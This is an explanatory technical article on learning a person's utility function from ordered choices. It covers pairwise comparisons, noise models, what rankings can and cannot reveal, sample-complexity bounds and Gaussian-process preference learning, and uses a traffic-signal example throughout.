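# Learning a person's utility function from ordered choices, and how far it can be trusted to train policies

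## What does it mean to learn a utility function from ordered choices?

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they value, usually so that a computer program can make or recommend a decision for them. The result is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. In the ordered form of the method, the person says which of two options is better, or ranks several, without giving any numbers, and the program infers the numbers from the order.

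A traffic engineer might have to choose the signal timing at a busy junction, where long green phases for the main road speed up cars but delay the trams that cross it. A simulator can predict both delays under any setting. The engineer cannot say how many seconds of car delay one second of tram delay is worth, but can look at two simulated results and say which is better. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) gave two experts from the city of Amsterdam a harder problem of this kind, with 11 measures of delay and queue length.

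Suppose the simulator gives these average delays, in seconds per vehicle. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

| Setting | Car delay | Tram delay | Utility with weights 0.4 (cars) and 0.6 (trams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −28 |
| B | 30 | 35 | −33 |
| C | 34 | 26 | −29.2 |

Car delay and tram delay are the *objectives*, the measurable things that a decision affects. A setting's *outcome profile* is the list of values it achieves on all the objectives, which is (40, 20) for A. Each setting is a very simple *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. A more complex policy could change the lights according to how many cars and trams were waiting. It would also have an average delay for cars and for trams, and therefore an outcome profile.

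The engineer's utility function u turns an outcome profile into one number. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that every person has such a function, that the person has no direct access to it, and that it rises whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. The last assumption makes some questions unnecessary. For example, a setting with delays of 45 and 36 seconds is worse than B on both objectives, so the engineer doesn't need to compare the two.

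The simplest candidate is a *linear utility*, a weighted sum of the objectives. Here it is

u = −(w × car delay + (1 − w) × tram delay),

with a minus sign because delay is bad. Learning a linear utility means learning the weights, which in this case is the single number w. At w = 0.4 setting A comes first, as in the table. At w = 0.7 setting B does, a hair ahead of C. Real preferences may well bend where this formula is straight: an engineer might care little about tram delay until passengers start to miss their connections, and a great deal after that.

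A *query* is one question put to the person. It can be a pairwise comparison (is A better than C?), a ranking of several options, or a request to sort options into groups.

### Why people compare and do not score

The engineer could instead rate each setting out of ten. Zintgraf and colleagues advise against this, arguing that numbers are an unnatural way to express how much someone likes something and that scores drift over time with a person's mood. They cite earlier work for these points and for the claim that relative judgments stay more consistent. Their own experiments compared different kinds of ordered query and did not test scoring.

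If a good mood in the morning adds the same amount m to how the engineer values everything, a rating of A records u(A) + m. A comparison of A with C sets u(A) + m against u(C) + m, so m cancels. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described this effect in people judging handwriting, who see more excellence in both specimens when they are in a generous mood. He also described an opposite effect, in which one unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. A comparison exaggerates that contrast, which separate ratings might avoid.

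Thurstone's later paper *The Measurement of Value* adds that people differ enormously in how freely they use superlatives. This matters most when a researcher pools many people's ratings, since one engineer who calls everything excellent may do so consistently. Thurstone also observed that people who try to sort items into equally spaced categories fail to make the spaces equal, so even on one person's scale, the step from 6 to 7 need not match the step from 8 to 9.

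The program may need more comparisons than ratings, because a comparison gives only one of two answers, while a rating gives a point on a scale.

### When an order has a utility function

Some patterns of preference can't be represented by assigning a number to each option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), when the set of options is finite, a utility function that reproduces a person's order exists if and only if their preferences are complete and transitive.

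*Completeness* means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who violates completeness because they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but do not consider them equally bad either.

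*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A violates transitivity. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

(With infinitely many outcomes even these two conditions are not enough. An engineer who puts trams absolutely first, and looks at cars only to break exact ties, has complete and transitive preferences, yet no single number can express them if delays vary continuously.)

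A program that offers two buttons cannot detect a failure of completeness, because it records an answer whether or not the engineer has a preference. If "preference" just means what a person chooses, completeness holds automatically. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may lack such a judgment. How much this matters depends on whether the person could form one. Sometimes a little thought would lead to one particular preference, and the query merely prompts that thought. Sometimes the person could settle on any of several preferences, and the questioning may help create the one the program records. In other cases the person cannot form a preference at all, because the advantages of the two options have no common measure.

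The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. The collector with cyclic tastes would pay 10 cents to swap A for C, another 10 to swap C for B, and another 10 to swap B for A. She then holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she would always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already paid, and critics have questioned this assumption. Transitivity is even more doubtful as a description of how people choose. An engineer may be indifferent to one extra second of tram delay, and to each further second up to sixty. Transitivity would then require indifference between the first setting and the last, but the engineer may firmly prefer the first. This is likely to happen when a simulator produces hundreds of nearly identical settings.

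### Answers with errors in them

People also contradict themselves about one and the same pair. Thurstone's 1927 paper starts from the fact that an observer gives different judgments of the same two items on different occasions, and he concluded that the inner response to an item fluctuates around a typical value. Later researchers call models built on this idea random utility models. The person prefers a to b on a given occasion if

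u(a) + error > u(b) + error,

with a separate chance error on each side. Zintgraf and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution, as the simplest version of Thurstone's law does. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses a slightly different bell curve for the difference between the two errors and so arrives at a convenient formula:

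P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

Suppose the engineer's utilities are those in the table and the errors are of the size the formula implies. Setting A is 1.2 units better than C, so the engineer prefers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77, and wrongly ranks C above A nearly one time in four. Setting A is 5 units better than B, so the engineer prefers A to B with probability 0.993. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the probability of preferring A to C would be 0.80.

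Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding 100 to every utility changes nothing. Utilities are measured in units of the person's own inconsistency, so an engineer with the same tastes who chose more consistently would have the same utilities multiplied by some number above 1. The model therefore treats frequent reversals as a sign that two options are close in value. But two settings may be far apart in value and still hard to compare because one of them is confusing to look at. Thurstone's full law allows for this by giving each item its own spread of errors, but the Bradley–Terry formula does not.

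Chance errors can also produce cycles in the answers of someone whose preferences are transitive. If the engineer compares A with B, B with C and C with A, and the errors are independent, the three answers form a cycle about once in a hundred times. If the three settings had equal value, this would happen one time in four. An occasional cycle is therefore weak evidence that a person has no utility function. A program built on a random utility model will treat a cycle as error, even when it reflects the person's actual preferences.

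### From answers to a policy

The program asks the person to compare options, estimates the utility function from the answers, and then chooses or trains a policy. Suppose it asks the engineer to compare A with C, and the engineer prefers A. If the utility is linear and the answer is free of error, w must be below 0.5, because A and C tie at 0.5. A also beats B for every w below 0.5, so the program can recommend A after one query, even though it knows only that w is between 0 and 0.5.

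Boutilier (2002) points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a program can usually find the best decision without fully knowing a person's preferences. The utilities of outcomes that cannot occur don't affect the choice, and learning some of the others would hardly change it.

Once the program allows for error, the engineer's answer makes values of w below 0.5 more probable but doesn't rule out the others. The estimate is then a probability distribution over possible utility functions. Zintgraf and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. They repeat the first two steps, choosing each new query based on the answers so far.

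For the third step, they assume that a planning program has already produced a *coverage set*, a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function considered possible. The step is then to pick a policy from that set. The alternative is to estimate the utility function first and then train a policy to score well on it. This avoids computing policies that the person would never want, but an error in the estimate then affects the training itself.

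### Where the method came from

Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto imagined offering a person two bundles of goods and adjusting one until the person could no longer choose between them. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, credits Thurstone with the first real attempt at such an experiment, in 1930, at the suggestion of the economist Henry Schultz. Thurstone asked one woman to compare a bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, with more than 200 other combinations. He then drew a curve that separated, as far as possible, the bundles she preferred from those she did not, ignoring some stray answers. He did the same for hats and overcoats, and used both sets of answers to predict her choices between shoes and overcoats quite well. The economists Mordecai Ezekiel and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen both objected that the choices were hypothetical, and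 that what people say they would choose is not what they choose. Moscati finds that the experiment had almost no influence on the economics of the 1930s.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based utility on choices between lotteries, which reveal how large the differences between outcomes are as well as their order. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) became a standard reference for decisions in which each outcome has several attributes, as the traffic engineer's do. The methods of that period required long interviews. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports that, as a result, clinicians in prenatal testing often used a single utility function for all patients. They recommended a test to every woman over 35, although the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt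 about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The paper's program started with a probability distribution estimated from other women's utilities, asked the question most likely to improve the decision, and stopped when the expected loss from stopping was small.

Boutilier's paper, two years later, treated the questioning as a planning problem. Each question carries a penalty, answers can be wrong, and a question may be worth asking only because of the questions it leads to. Both programs used questions about lotteries, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The traffic engineer only compares pairs of certain outcomes, and those choices give a program less information.

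## How much can ordered answers reveal?

An engineer who compared every pair of signal settings without error would give the program a complete ranking, and more questions of the same kind would add nothing. Any utility function whose values rise along the ranking fits the answers equally well, so if one function fits, its cube does too. Utility is *ordinal* when only the order of its numbers has meaning. *Cardinal* utility also measures how large the differences between outcomes are relative to one another.

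Suppose two engineers both rank setting A first, C second and B last. On a scale where B has utility 0 and A has utility 1, C has utility 0.3 for the first engineer and 0.7 for the second. They answer every comparison of the three settings in the same way. A supplier then offers a new controller that is equally likely to perform like A or like B. Its expected utility, the average of the two utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 for both engineers, so the first prefers the controller to C and the second prefers C.

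| | Utility of C | Expected utility of the new controller | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 0.3 | 0.5 | New controller |
| Second engineer | 0.7 | 0.5 | C |

A ranking is enough if the engineer cares only about average delays, because ranking the outcome profiles then also ranks the policies. Distances matter once the engineer cares about what happens on each particular day. The engineer then has to compare a policy that produces C's delays every day with one that produces A's on half the days and B's on the rest, which is the same gamble as before.

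In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about a reward function (a utility function that gives a number to each step of a process). For most kinds, what remains unknown doesn't affect which policy is best in the same environment. They single out error-free comparisons as an exception, because an order is not enough to identify the best policy when chance affects the outcome.

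A similar problem arises even when no chance is involved, if one policy must handle many situations and the person compares options only within each situation. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this for language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They imagine two models that differ on only two prompts, with model 1 better on one and model 2 better on the other. Two developers can agree on both judgments but want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Since their comparisons are identical, an algorithm that uses only those comparisons must give both developers the same model. Asking the developers to compare the models as a whole would settle the matter, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a person might need weeks to answer. The Amsterdam traffic experts had an easier task, since 11 numbers described each option.

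### Questions about lotteries

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The *standard gamble* uses choices between lotteries and certain outcomes to find the missing distances. For setting C it works like this:

1. The engineer ranks the settings. The program gives the worst, B, a utility of 0 and the best, A, a utility of 1.
2. The program offers a choice between C for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, starting at p = 0.5.
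3. If the engineer takes C, the program raises p. If the engineer takes the gamble, it lowers p. Each answer halves the range in which the turning point can lie.
4. The value of p at which the engineer no longer cares which to take is the utility of C.

Each answer is an ordered choice with no number in it, but seven answers without error narrow the range to less than one percentage point.

The justification is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about people whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Continuity* means that if the engineer prefers A to C and C to B, then the engineer finds some gamble between A and B as good as C. *Independence* means that an engineer who prefers A to C also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of C, provided the other 70% is the same in both lotteries. A person satisfies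 all four conditions if and only if ranking lotteries by the expected value of some utility function gives the same order as the person's preferences. Only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The turning point can serve as a utility because it lets us reduce every policy to a single chance of the best outcome. Suppose a policy yields A on 20% of days, C on 50% and B on 30%, and an engineer finds C exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. By independence, replacing every C with that gamble leaves the policy as good as before. The policy is then a single gamble with a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 chance of A, and B otherwise. The engineer wants the chance of A to be as large as possible, and that chance equals the policy's expected utility.

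People often violate independence in experiments, as a later section discusses. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. An engineer who would not accept any probability of a fatal accident, however small, in return for shorter delays has such a priority, so the standard gamble has no turning point. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that some priorities should be absolute, such as an AI system putting an instruction to shut down above any gain on its task. The paper represents such preferences with several utilities in order of priority, where a lower one counts only if all the higher ones tie.

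The standard gamble also mixes the value of an outcome with the person's attitude to risk. A cautious engineer takes C for certain more readily than a bolder colleague who likes the three settings just as much, so C gets a higher number for the cautious engineer. The program needs this mixture to choose among risky policies, but the number is a poor guide to how pleased the engineer would be with C.

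### Assuming a form for the utility function

Choices among outcomes that involve no risk can also yield distances, if the program assumes a shape for the utility function. Under linear utility, the program could adjust a hypothetical setting until the engineer finds it exactly as good as A. If this happens at 34 seconds of car delay and 24 of tram delay, against A's 40 and 20, then six seconds of car delay matter as much as four of tram delay. With weight w on car delay and 1 − w on tram delay, 6w = 4(1 − w), so w = 0.4. The table of delays uses this weight, and its utilities put C at 0.76 on a scale where B is 0 and A is 1.

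Further comparisons can test part of this assumption. If utility is linear, six seconds for cars should be worth four for trams at short delays as well as long ones, and the engineer may answer otherwise. But no comparison of guaranteed outcomes can test the figure of 0.76. If we cube the utilities on the 0–1 scale, A stays at 1 and B at 0, while C drops to 0.44. The cubed utilities predict the same answers about guaranteed outcomes, but they imply that the engineer prefers the even gamble to C. A linear utility that predicts every choice between guaranteed outcomes can therefore be wrong about choices that involve risk.

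In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, researchers usually assume that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its steps, with later steps discounted somewhat. Ordered answers about sequences can then reveal distances between utilities. Ignoring the discount, an engineer who prefers two days of C to one day of A and one of B must have 2u(C) > u(A) + u(B), which puts C above 0.5. Skalse and colleagues show that how much the order reveals depends on the environment. In some environments, the complete order of all possible sequences fixes everything about the rewards that can occur except their unit. In others, it leaves open any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

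### Reading reversals as distance

Under a noise model, a person's errors supply information that perfect answers would lack. Rearranged, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference between two options' utilities as the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If the engineer prefers A to C in 77% of many repeats, the difference is ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. If the engineer prefers C to B in 97.8% of repeats, it is about 3.8. C's utility is then 3.8/(1.2 + 3.8) = 0.76 of the way from B's to A's, and the program can calculate this without lotteries or a linear formula.

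Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones, but they warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. For example, suppose an engineer presses the wrong button on one query in ten, whatever the options are. The reversals are then equally frequent for every pair, so they carry no information about how far apart two options are in utility.

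Large differences are especially hard to measure this way. With a difference of 5 units, the engineer chooses the better option 99.3% of the time, and with a difference of 7 units, 99.9%. A hundred repeats would produce an average of 0.7 reversals in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses differ only in that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People will choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so the formula gives the two improvements equal importance. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to calculate a frequency. A program can partly compensate by assuming that similar options have similar utilities.

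A person may also reverse her choice between options that are not close in utility. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare may choose at random, and so answer differently when the same query is repeated. A noise model would then assign similar utilities to two very different options. Pooling many people's answers creates another ambiguity, because the minority in a 60–40 split may care far more than the majority. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), pooled choice probabilities do not in general identify which of two responses has the higher total welfare.

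### Asking how strong a preference is

The program could ask the engineer whether going from B to C is a bigger improvement than going from C to A. If the answer is yes, C's utility is above 0.5, and the engineer's attitude to risk doesn't affect the answer. But this method can require many questions. In *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021) calculate that with ten outcomes, a person would need to answer 45 questions to give all the preferences between outcomes, and 4,950 to compare all the differences.

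One proposal is to have the person label each ordinary choice with the strength of their preference, from 0 for indifference up to some maximum. The person uses separate labels for options they cannot compare and for preferences whose strength they cannot judge. The method uses only the order of the labels. A preference labeled 4 is stronger than one labeled 2, but not necessarily twice as strong, and two preferences with the same label are not ranked against each other. For this to work, the labels must never contradict the true order of the differences in utility.

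As an alternative, Jansen and colleagues time the person and treat a quicker choice as a stronger preference. They prove that this recovers the true order of differences if time and strength match perfectly. To skip questions whose answers follow from transitivity, they also need strengths, calculated as 1/time, to add up. An engineer who took two seconds to prefer A to C and three to prefer C to B would then have to take exactly 1.2 seconds to prefer A to B. They call this assumption rather strong, and people seem unlikely to meet it. Even without this assumption, the method goes wrong if a confusing display slows the engineer down.

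Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response of a language model with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Participants reported that each item took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one experiment, the two models differed on only three prompts, so participants could also say which model they preferred overall. A training method that used the amounts favoured a model that the participant judged at least as good as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices. This is fairly direct evidence that the amounts contain useful information, although nobody paid any money. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person.

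### How many answers a program needs

Even a program that assumes the right form has only a limited number of answers to learn from. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies linear utilities over m features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It distinguishes between predicting which option the person prefers in a new pair and recovering the weights. A program may predict these preferences well but fail to recover the weights.

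For prediction, let ε be the share of new pairs on which the program may be wrong, and δ the probability that it misses this target. Some outside source supplies pairs at random, and the person answers without error. On the order of

(1/ε)(m + log(1/δ))

answers are then enough. With 11 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 20 × (11 + 3) = 280, leaving out a constant factor. The bound follows from older work on classification, because each answer tells the program on which side of a flat boundary the difference between two options lies.

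Errors in the person's answers can make prediction far harder. Under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, the person's choice between two nearly equal options is close to a coin toss. If the source keeps supplying such a pair, the program needs a huge number of answers to learn which option is slightly better. Ge and colleagues prove that in the worst case this number grows exponentially in 1/ε. Their construction requires on the order of e^(1/ε) answers, or about 22,000 at ε = 0.1 and about 485 million at ε = 0.05. The result matters less for choosing a policy, because a mistake about a near-tie counts as a full prediction error but loses the person almost no utility.

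Prediction becomes feasible again if near-ties are rare and the pairs are well spread. The share of pairs on which the person's error rate is within t of one half must shrink at least as fast as some power of t, and the options must vary in every direction without bunching too tightly or including too many extreme cases. Ge and colleagues show that the number of answers needed then grows only polynomially, and that this holds for both standard noise models.

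Recovering the weights can fail even when the person never makes an error. If a source supplies only pairs in which one setting has shorter delays for both cars and trams, every engineer will choose that setting, whatever weight they put on trams. The program can then predict all future answers from this source perfectly, but it learns nothing about w, however many answers it collects.

A known noise model can make it possible to recover the weights, because the frequency of reversals then gives information even about these lopsided pairs. If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model or certain similar ones, and the supplied pairs differ in enough directions, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √((m + log(1/δ))/n) after n answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. This probably helps little when one option is worse in every respect, because a person who notices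 this will hardly ever choose that option, and fitting the model would then overestimate the difference in utility.

The program does much better if it can construct the pairs itself. With cars and trams, comparing A with C already shows which half of the range contains w, and the program can then invent a pair that splits that half. Ge and colleagues extend this to m features and show that, if the answers contain no errors, on the order of m log(√m/ε) answers locate the weights to within ε. For 11 features and ε = 0.05, that is about 67 answers, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor. The program must be able to present any combination of feature values, including those that no real policy achieves.

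When a person's answers contain errors, the program repeats each query many times and uses the majority answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of answers needed is still polynomial, but it can be enormous. For the same 11 features, with ε and δ both 0.05, the formula gives roughly 190,000, ignoring constant factors. One reason is that the formula assumes a very erratic person. Utilities run only from 0 to 1, so the person would choose the best possible option over the worst just 73% of the time. A more consistent person would need far fewer repeats. The calculation also assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent, which they are not if the person remembers the previous answer.

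### Limits that apply to every method

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that for linear utilities with d objectives, any method that always estimates the utility of every profile to within ε needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. The proof is by counting. Each comparison has three possible results (either option is better, or they tie), so Q questions produce at most 3^Q different records of answers. At precision ε, the method must distinguish a number of weight vectors at least proportional to (1/ε)^(d−1). If there are fewer records than weight vectors, two people with clearly different weights can produce the same record, and the method must be wrong about one of them.

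For six objectives and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 14 questions, again ignoring constants. It applies to deterministic methods and to randomized ones that never fail, but not to methods that may occasionally miss the target. The error-free procedure of Ge and colleagues comes close to this bound.

Without the linear assumption, finding the exact best outcome can take much more communication. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the amount can grow exponentially with the number of objectives if the program knows only that improving an objective never makes things worse. Their proof concerns the sum of two people's utilities and uses profiles that have the same positive score on half of the objectives and zero on the rest, so that none is better than another in every respect. With 20 objectives there are 184,756 such profiles. Each person is satisfied with some of them and indifferent among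 the others, and the method must find a profile that satisfies both people, if there is one.

The theorem does not cover a single person, but the same profiles show that learning even one person's preferences can take many comparisons. If an engineer is satisfied with exactly one of the 184,756 profiles, every comparison that leaves it out ends in a tie. Each comparison tests at most two profiles, so the program may need more than 90,000 comparisons to find the right one. Real preferences are unlikely to change so abruptly between similar profiles, and a program can often settle for a nearly best outcome. Still, the example shows that a program needs some assumption beyond "more is better" to learn about many objectives from a few dozen answers.

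If the engineer's answers are consistent and free of error, 19 comparisons are enough to find the best of 20 policies, because the winner of each comparison is compared with the next policy. This method requires no assumption about the form of the utility function.

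## How does a program estimate a utility function from noisy answers?

The 19 comparisons that find the best of 20 policies are enough only if the engineer never makes a mistake, because a single mistake can eliminate the best policy. The program could repeat every comparison, but applying what it learns about one outcome profile to similar ones takes less of the engineer's time. Chu and Ghahramani (2005) showed how to do this with pairwise comparisons in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and Zintgraf and colleagues built their Amsterdam program on the same method.

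### A probability distribution over utility functions

Before the first question, the program needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the utility functions that the engineer might have. A Gaussian process is one such distribution. For any list of outcome profiles, it gives their utilities a joint normal distribution. Two functions define it:

u ~ GP(m, k).

The mean m(v) is the program's guess at the utility of profile v before it has any answers. The kernel k(v, v′) is the covariance between the utilities of two profiles, so it determines how much an answer about one changes the estimate for the other. A common choice is to set m to zero everywhere and use the squared exponential kernel,

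k(v, v′) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the profiles and ℓ is a width. The kernel equals 1 for identical profiles and approaches 0 as they move apart. With a width of 10 seconds, it is 0.70 for settings A and C, which are 8.5 seconds apart, 0.62 for B and C, and only 0.20 for A and B.

Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, call the choice of kernel crucial because it determines how smooth the possible functions are. With a kernel width of one second, an answer about A and C would leave the estimate for B almost unchanged. With a very large width, the program could hardly represent an engineer whose priorities differ between short and long delays. Chu and Ghahramani choose the width that makes the engineer's answers most probable. They also describe a version with a separate width for each objective, which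 lets the program detect objectives that hardly matter.

### What one answer does

Chu and Ghahramani assume that the engineer's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The engineer then prefers a to b with probability

P(a over b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b))/(√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 is there because each option has its own error, and the difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2 σ. Statisticians call this formula a *probit likelihood*. With σ = 0.1, a utility gap of 0.1 gives Φ(0.71), or about 76%, and a gap of 0.3 gives Φ(2.12), or about 98%.

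Because only the size of a utility gap relative to σ matters, Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, fix σ at 1 and let the program learn the scale of the utilities. (They also drop the √2, so the same person has a σ that is √2 times larger in their notation.)

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answers:

p(u | answers) ∝ p(u) × Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(zₙ).

Each z is the utility of the option the engineer chose minus the utility of the other, divided by √2 σ. The result is the *posterior*, the program's updated distribution over utility functions.

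Suppose each setting starts with an estimated utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, σ is 0.1, and the engineer prefers A to C. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, gives an exact formula for the average utility of any profile after one answer. Here it comes to

new estimate of u(v) = 1.01 × (k(v, A) − k(v, C)).

The estimates are now 0.31 for A, −0.31 for C and −0.42 for B. The program has not asked about B, but its estimate for B is low because utility seems to fall from A to C, and B lies further in roughly the same direction. The program estimates a probability of about 75% that the engineer would choose A over B.

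### Approximating the posterior

The prior for the gap between A and C is a symmetrical bell curve. When the engineer chooses A, the factor Φ removes most of the side on which C is better, leaving a lopsided curve. After 30 answers, the posterior is a bell curve with one dimension for each option shown, multiplied by 30 such factors. To find the average utility of an option, the program would have to integrate this product over all the dimensions, and that integral has no general closed formula.

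Chu and Ghahramani use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The program first finds the peak by minimising

S(u) = −Σ ln Φ(zᵢ) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u,

where u is now the list of utilities of the options shown, and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of them. The first term is large when the utilities make the engineer's answers improbable, and the second when the prior makes the utilities improbable. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a standard search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The program then measures how sharply S curves at the peak. A sharp curve means a small uncertainty.

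The Laplace approximation can be poor when there are few answers. After the single answer above, the exact posterior gives the gap between A and C an average of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.48. The Laplace approximation gives 0.27 and 0.35, because the peak of a lopsided curve lies near its steep side. In *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) found the Laplace approximation less accurate than expectation propagation on the closely related problem of sorting items into two classes. Expectation propagation matches averages and spreads instead of the peak. Wu and Gardner use a third method, variational inference, which looks for a normal distribution close to the posterior as a whole.

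Ryzhov approximates the posterior after every answer. The program calculates the exact average and covariance given the new answer, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian process that has these values, and uses that process as the prior for the next answer. Each update needs only a short formula, but it starts from an estimate that already contains some error. Ryzhov proves that the estimates can still converge on the best option if the program sometimes replaces the pair it would otherwise ask about with two points closer together on the line between them, which keeps the errors from building up. The proof assumes that the program can show any point in a continuous region, so it doesn't cover an engineer who chooses from a fixed list of policies.

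### When answers contradict each other

Suppose the engineer later prefers C to A, contradicting an earlier answer. The program can use both answers without identifying which was the mistake. Zintgraf and colleagues keep such pairs in the data and report that removing them made no significant difference in their experiments.

Under the Laplace approximation, the estimated utility gap between A and C was 0.27 after the first answer, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The contradictory answer reduced the estimate to 0 and the standard deviation to 0.12. The uncertainty fell because the model treats a reversal as evidence that A and C have nearly equal utility. In Ryzhov's version, every answer reduces the uncertainty, whatever the engineer chooses.

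The estimate becomes more uncertain only if the program also re-estimates σ. Reversals make a larger σ more plausible, and a larger σ gives each answer less weight. If σ rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the same two answers would give an estimated gap of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.34.

### Choosing the next option

The program now has an estimate and an uncertainty for every policy on its list, and must decide which one to show next. It could show the policy with the highest estimate, or one about which it knows little. Brochu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between *exploitation* and *exploration*. Zintgraf and colleagues handle it with *expected improvement*:

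EI(v) = E[max(u(v) − u*, 0)],

where u* is the estimated utility of the best option so far. An option gets credit for the chance that it is better than u*, but no penalty for the chance that it is worse, since the engineer can simply reject it. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals (μ − u*)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (μ − u*)/s and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With u* = 0.80, three policies might compare like this:

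| Policy | Estimated utility | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |

The program shows E, although D has a higher estimate. F's estimate is as uncertain as E's, but F has almost no chance of being the best, so the program may never show it. In the pairwise version of the Amsterdam program, the winner of the previous comparison stays on the screen and the newly selected option appears beside it.

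Zintgraf and colleagues calculate expected improvement only for outcome profiles that some policy can achieve. Without this limit, the search would move towards a junction where no one is delayed. They argue that showing impossible options could bias the engineer, create unrealistic expectations and waste questions. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) goes further and shows only outcomes the program has already observed, because people may be disappointed to learn that an option they chose doesn't exist. By contrast, *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) allows pairs of hypothetical outcomes.

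Wang and colleagues found that a Gaussian process performed worse when the program could show only observed outcomes. This is consistent with Ge and colleagues' finding that a program learns weights much faster if it can invent its own pairs.

### Using the fact that more is better

A Gaussian process does not require utility to rise as delays get shorter. Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, point out that a function drawn from a Gaussian process prior will almost surely decrease somewhere as an objective improves. Zintgraf and colleagues use two methods to correct this.

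The prior mean m(v) can be a linear function instead of zero. It is a sum of the objectives with equal weights, so the program starts by assuming that the engineer cares equally about every objective. The final estimate can still be nonlinear, because the kernel allows departures from the mean.

The other is a set of virtual comparisons. Whenever the program selects a profile, it adds two answers to the data without asking the engineer. The profile beats an imaginary one with the worst value on every objective and loses to an imaginary one with the best. Anyone who prefers more of every objective would give these answers.

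They tested both devices on simulated users with five objectives, averaging over 100 runs for each type of query. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of five rising curves, some shaped like staircases and some like cubic polynomials. The noise was very low (σ = 0.01), so a user chose correctly about 98% of the time even when two options differed by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

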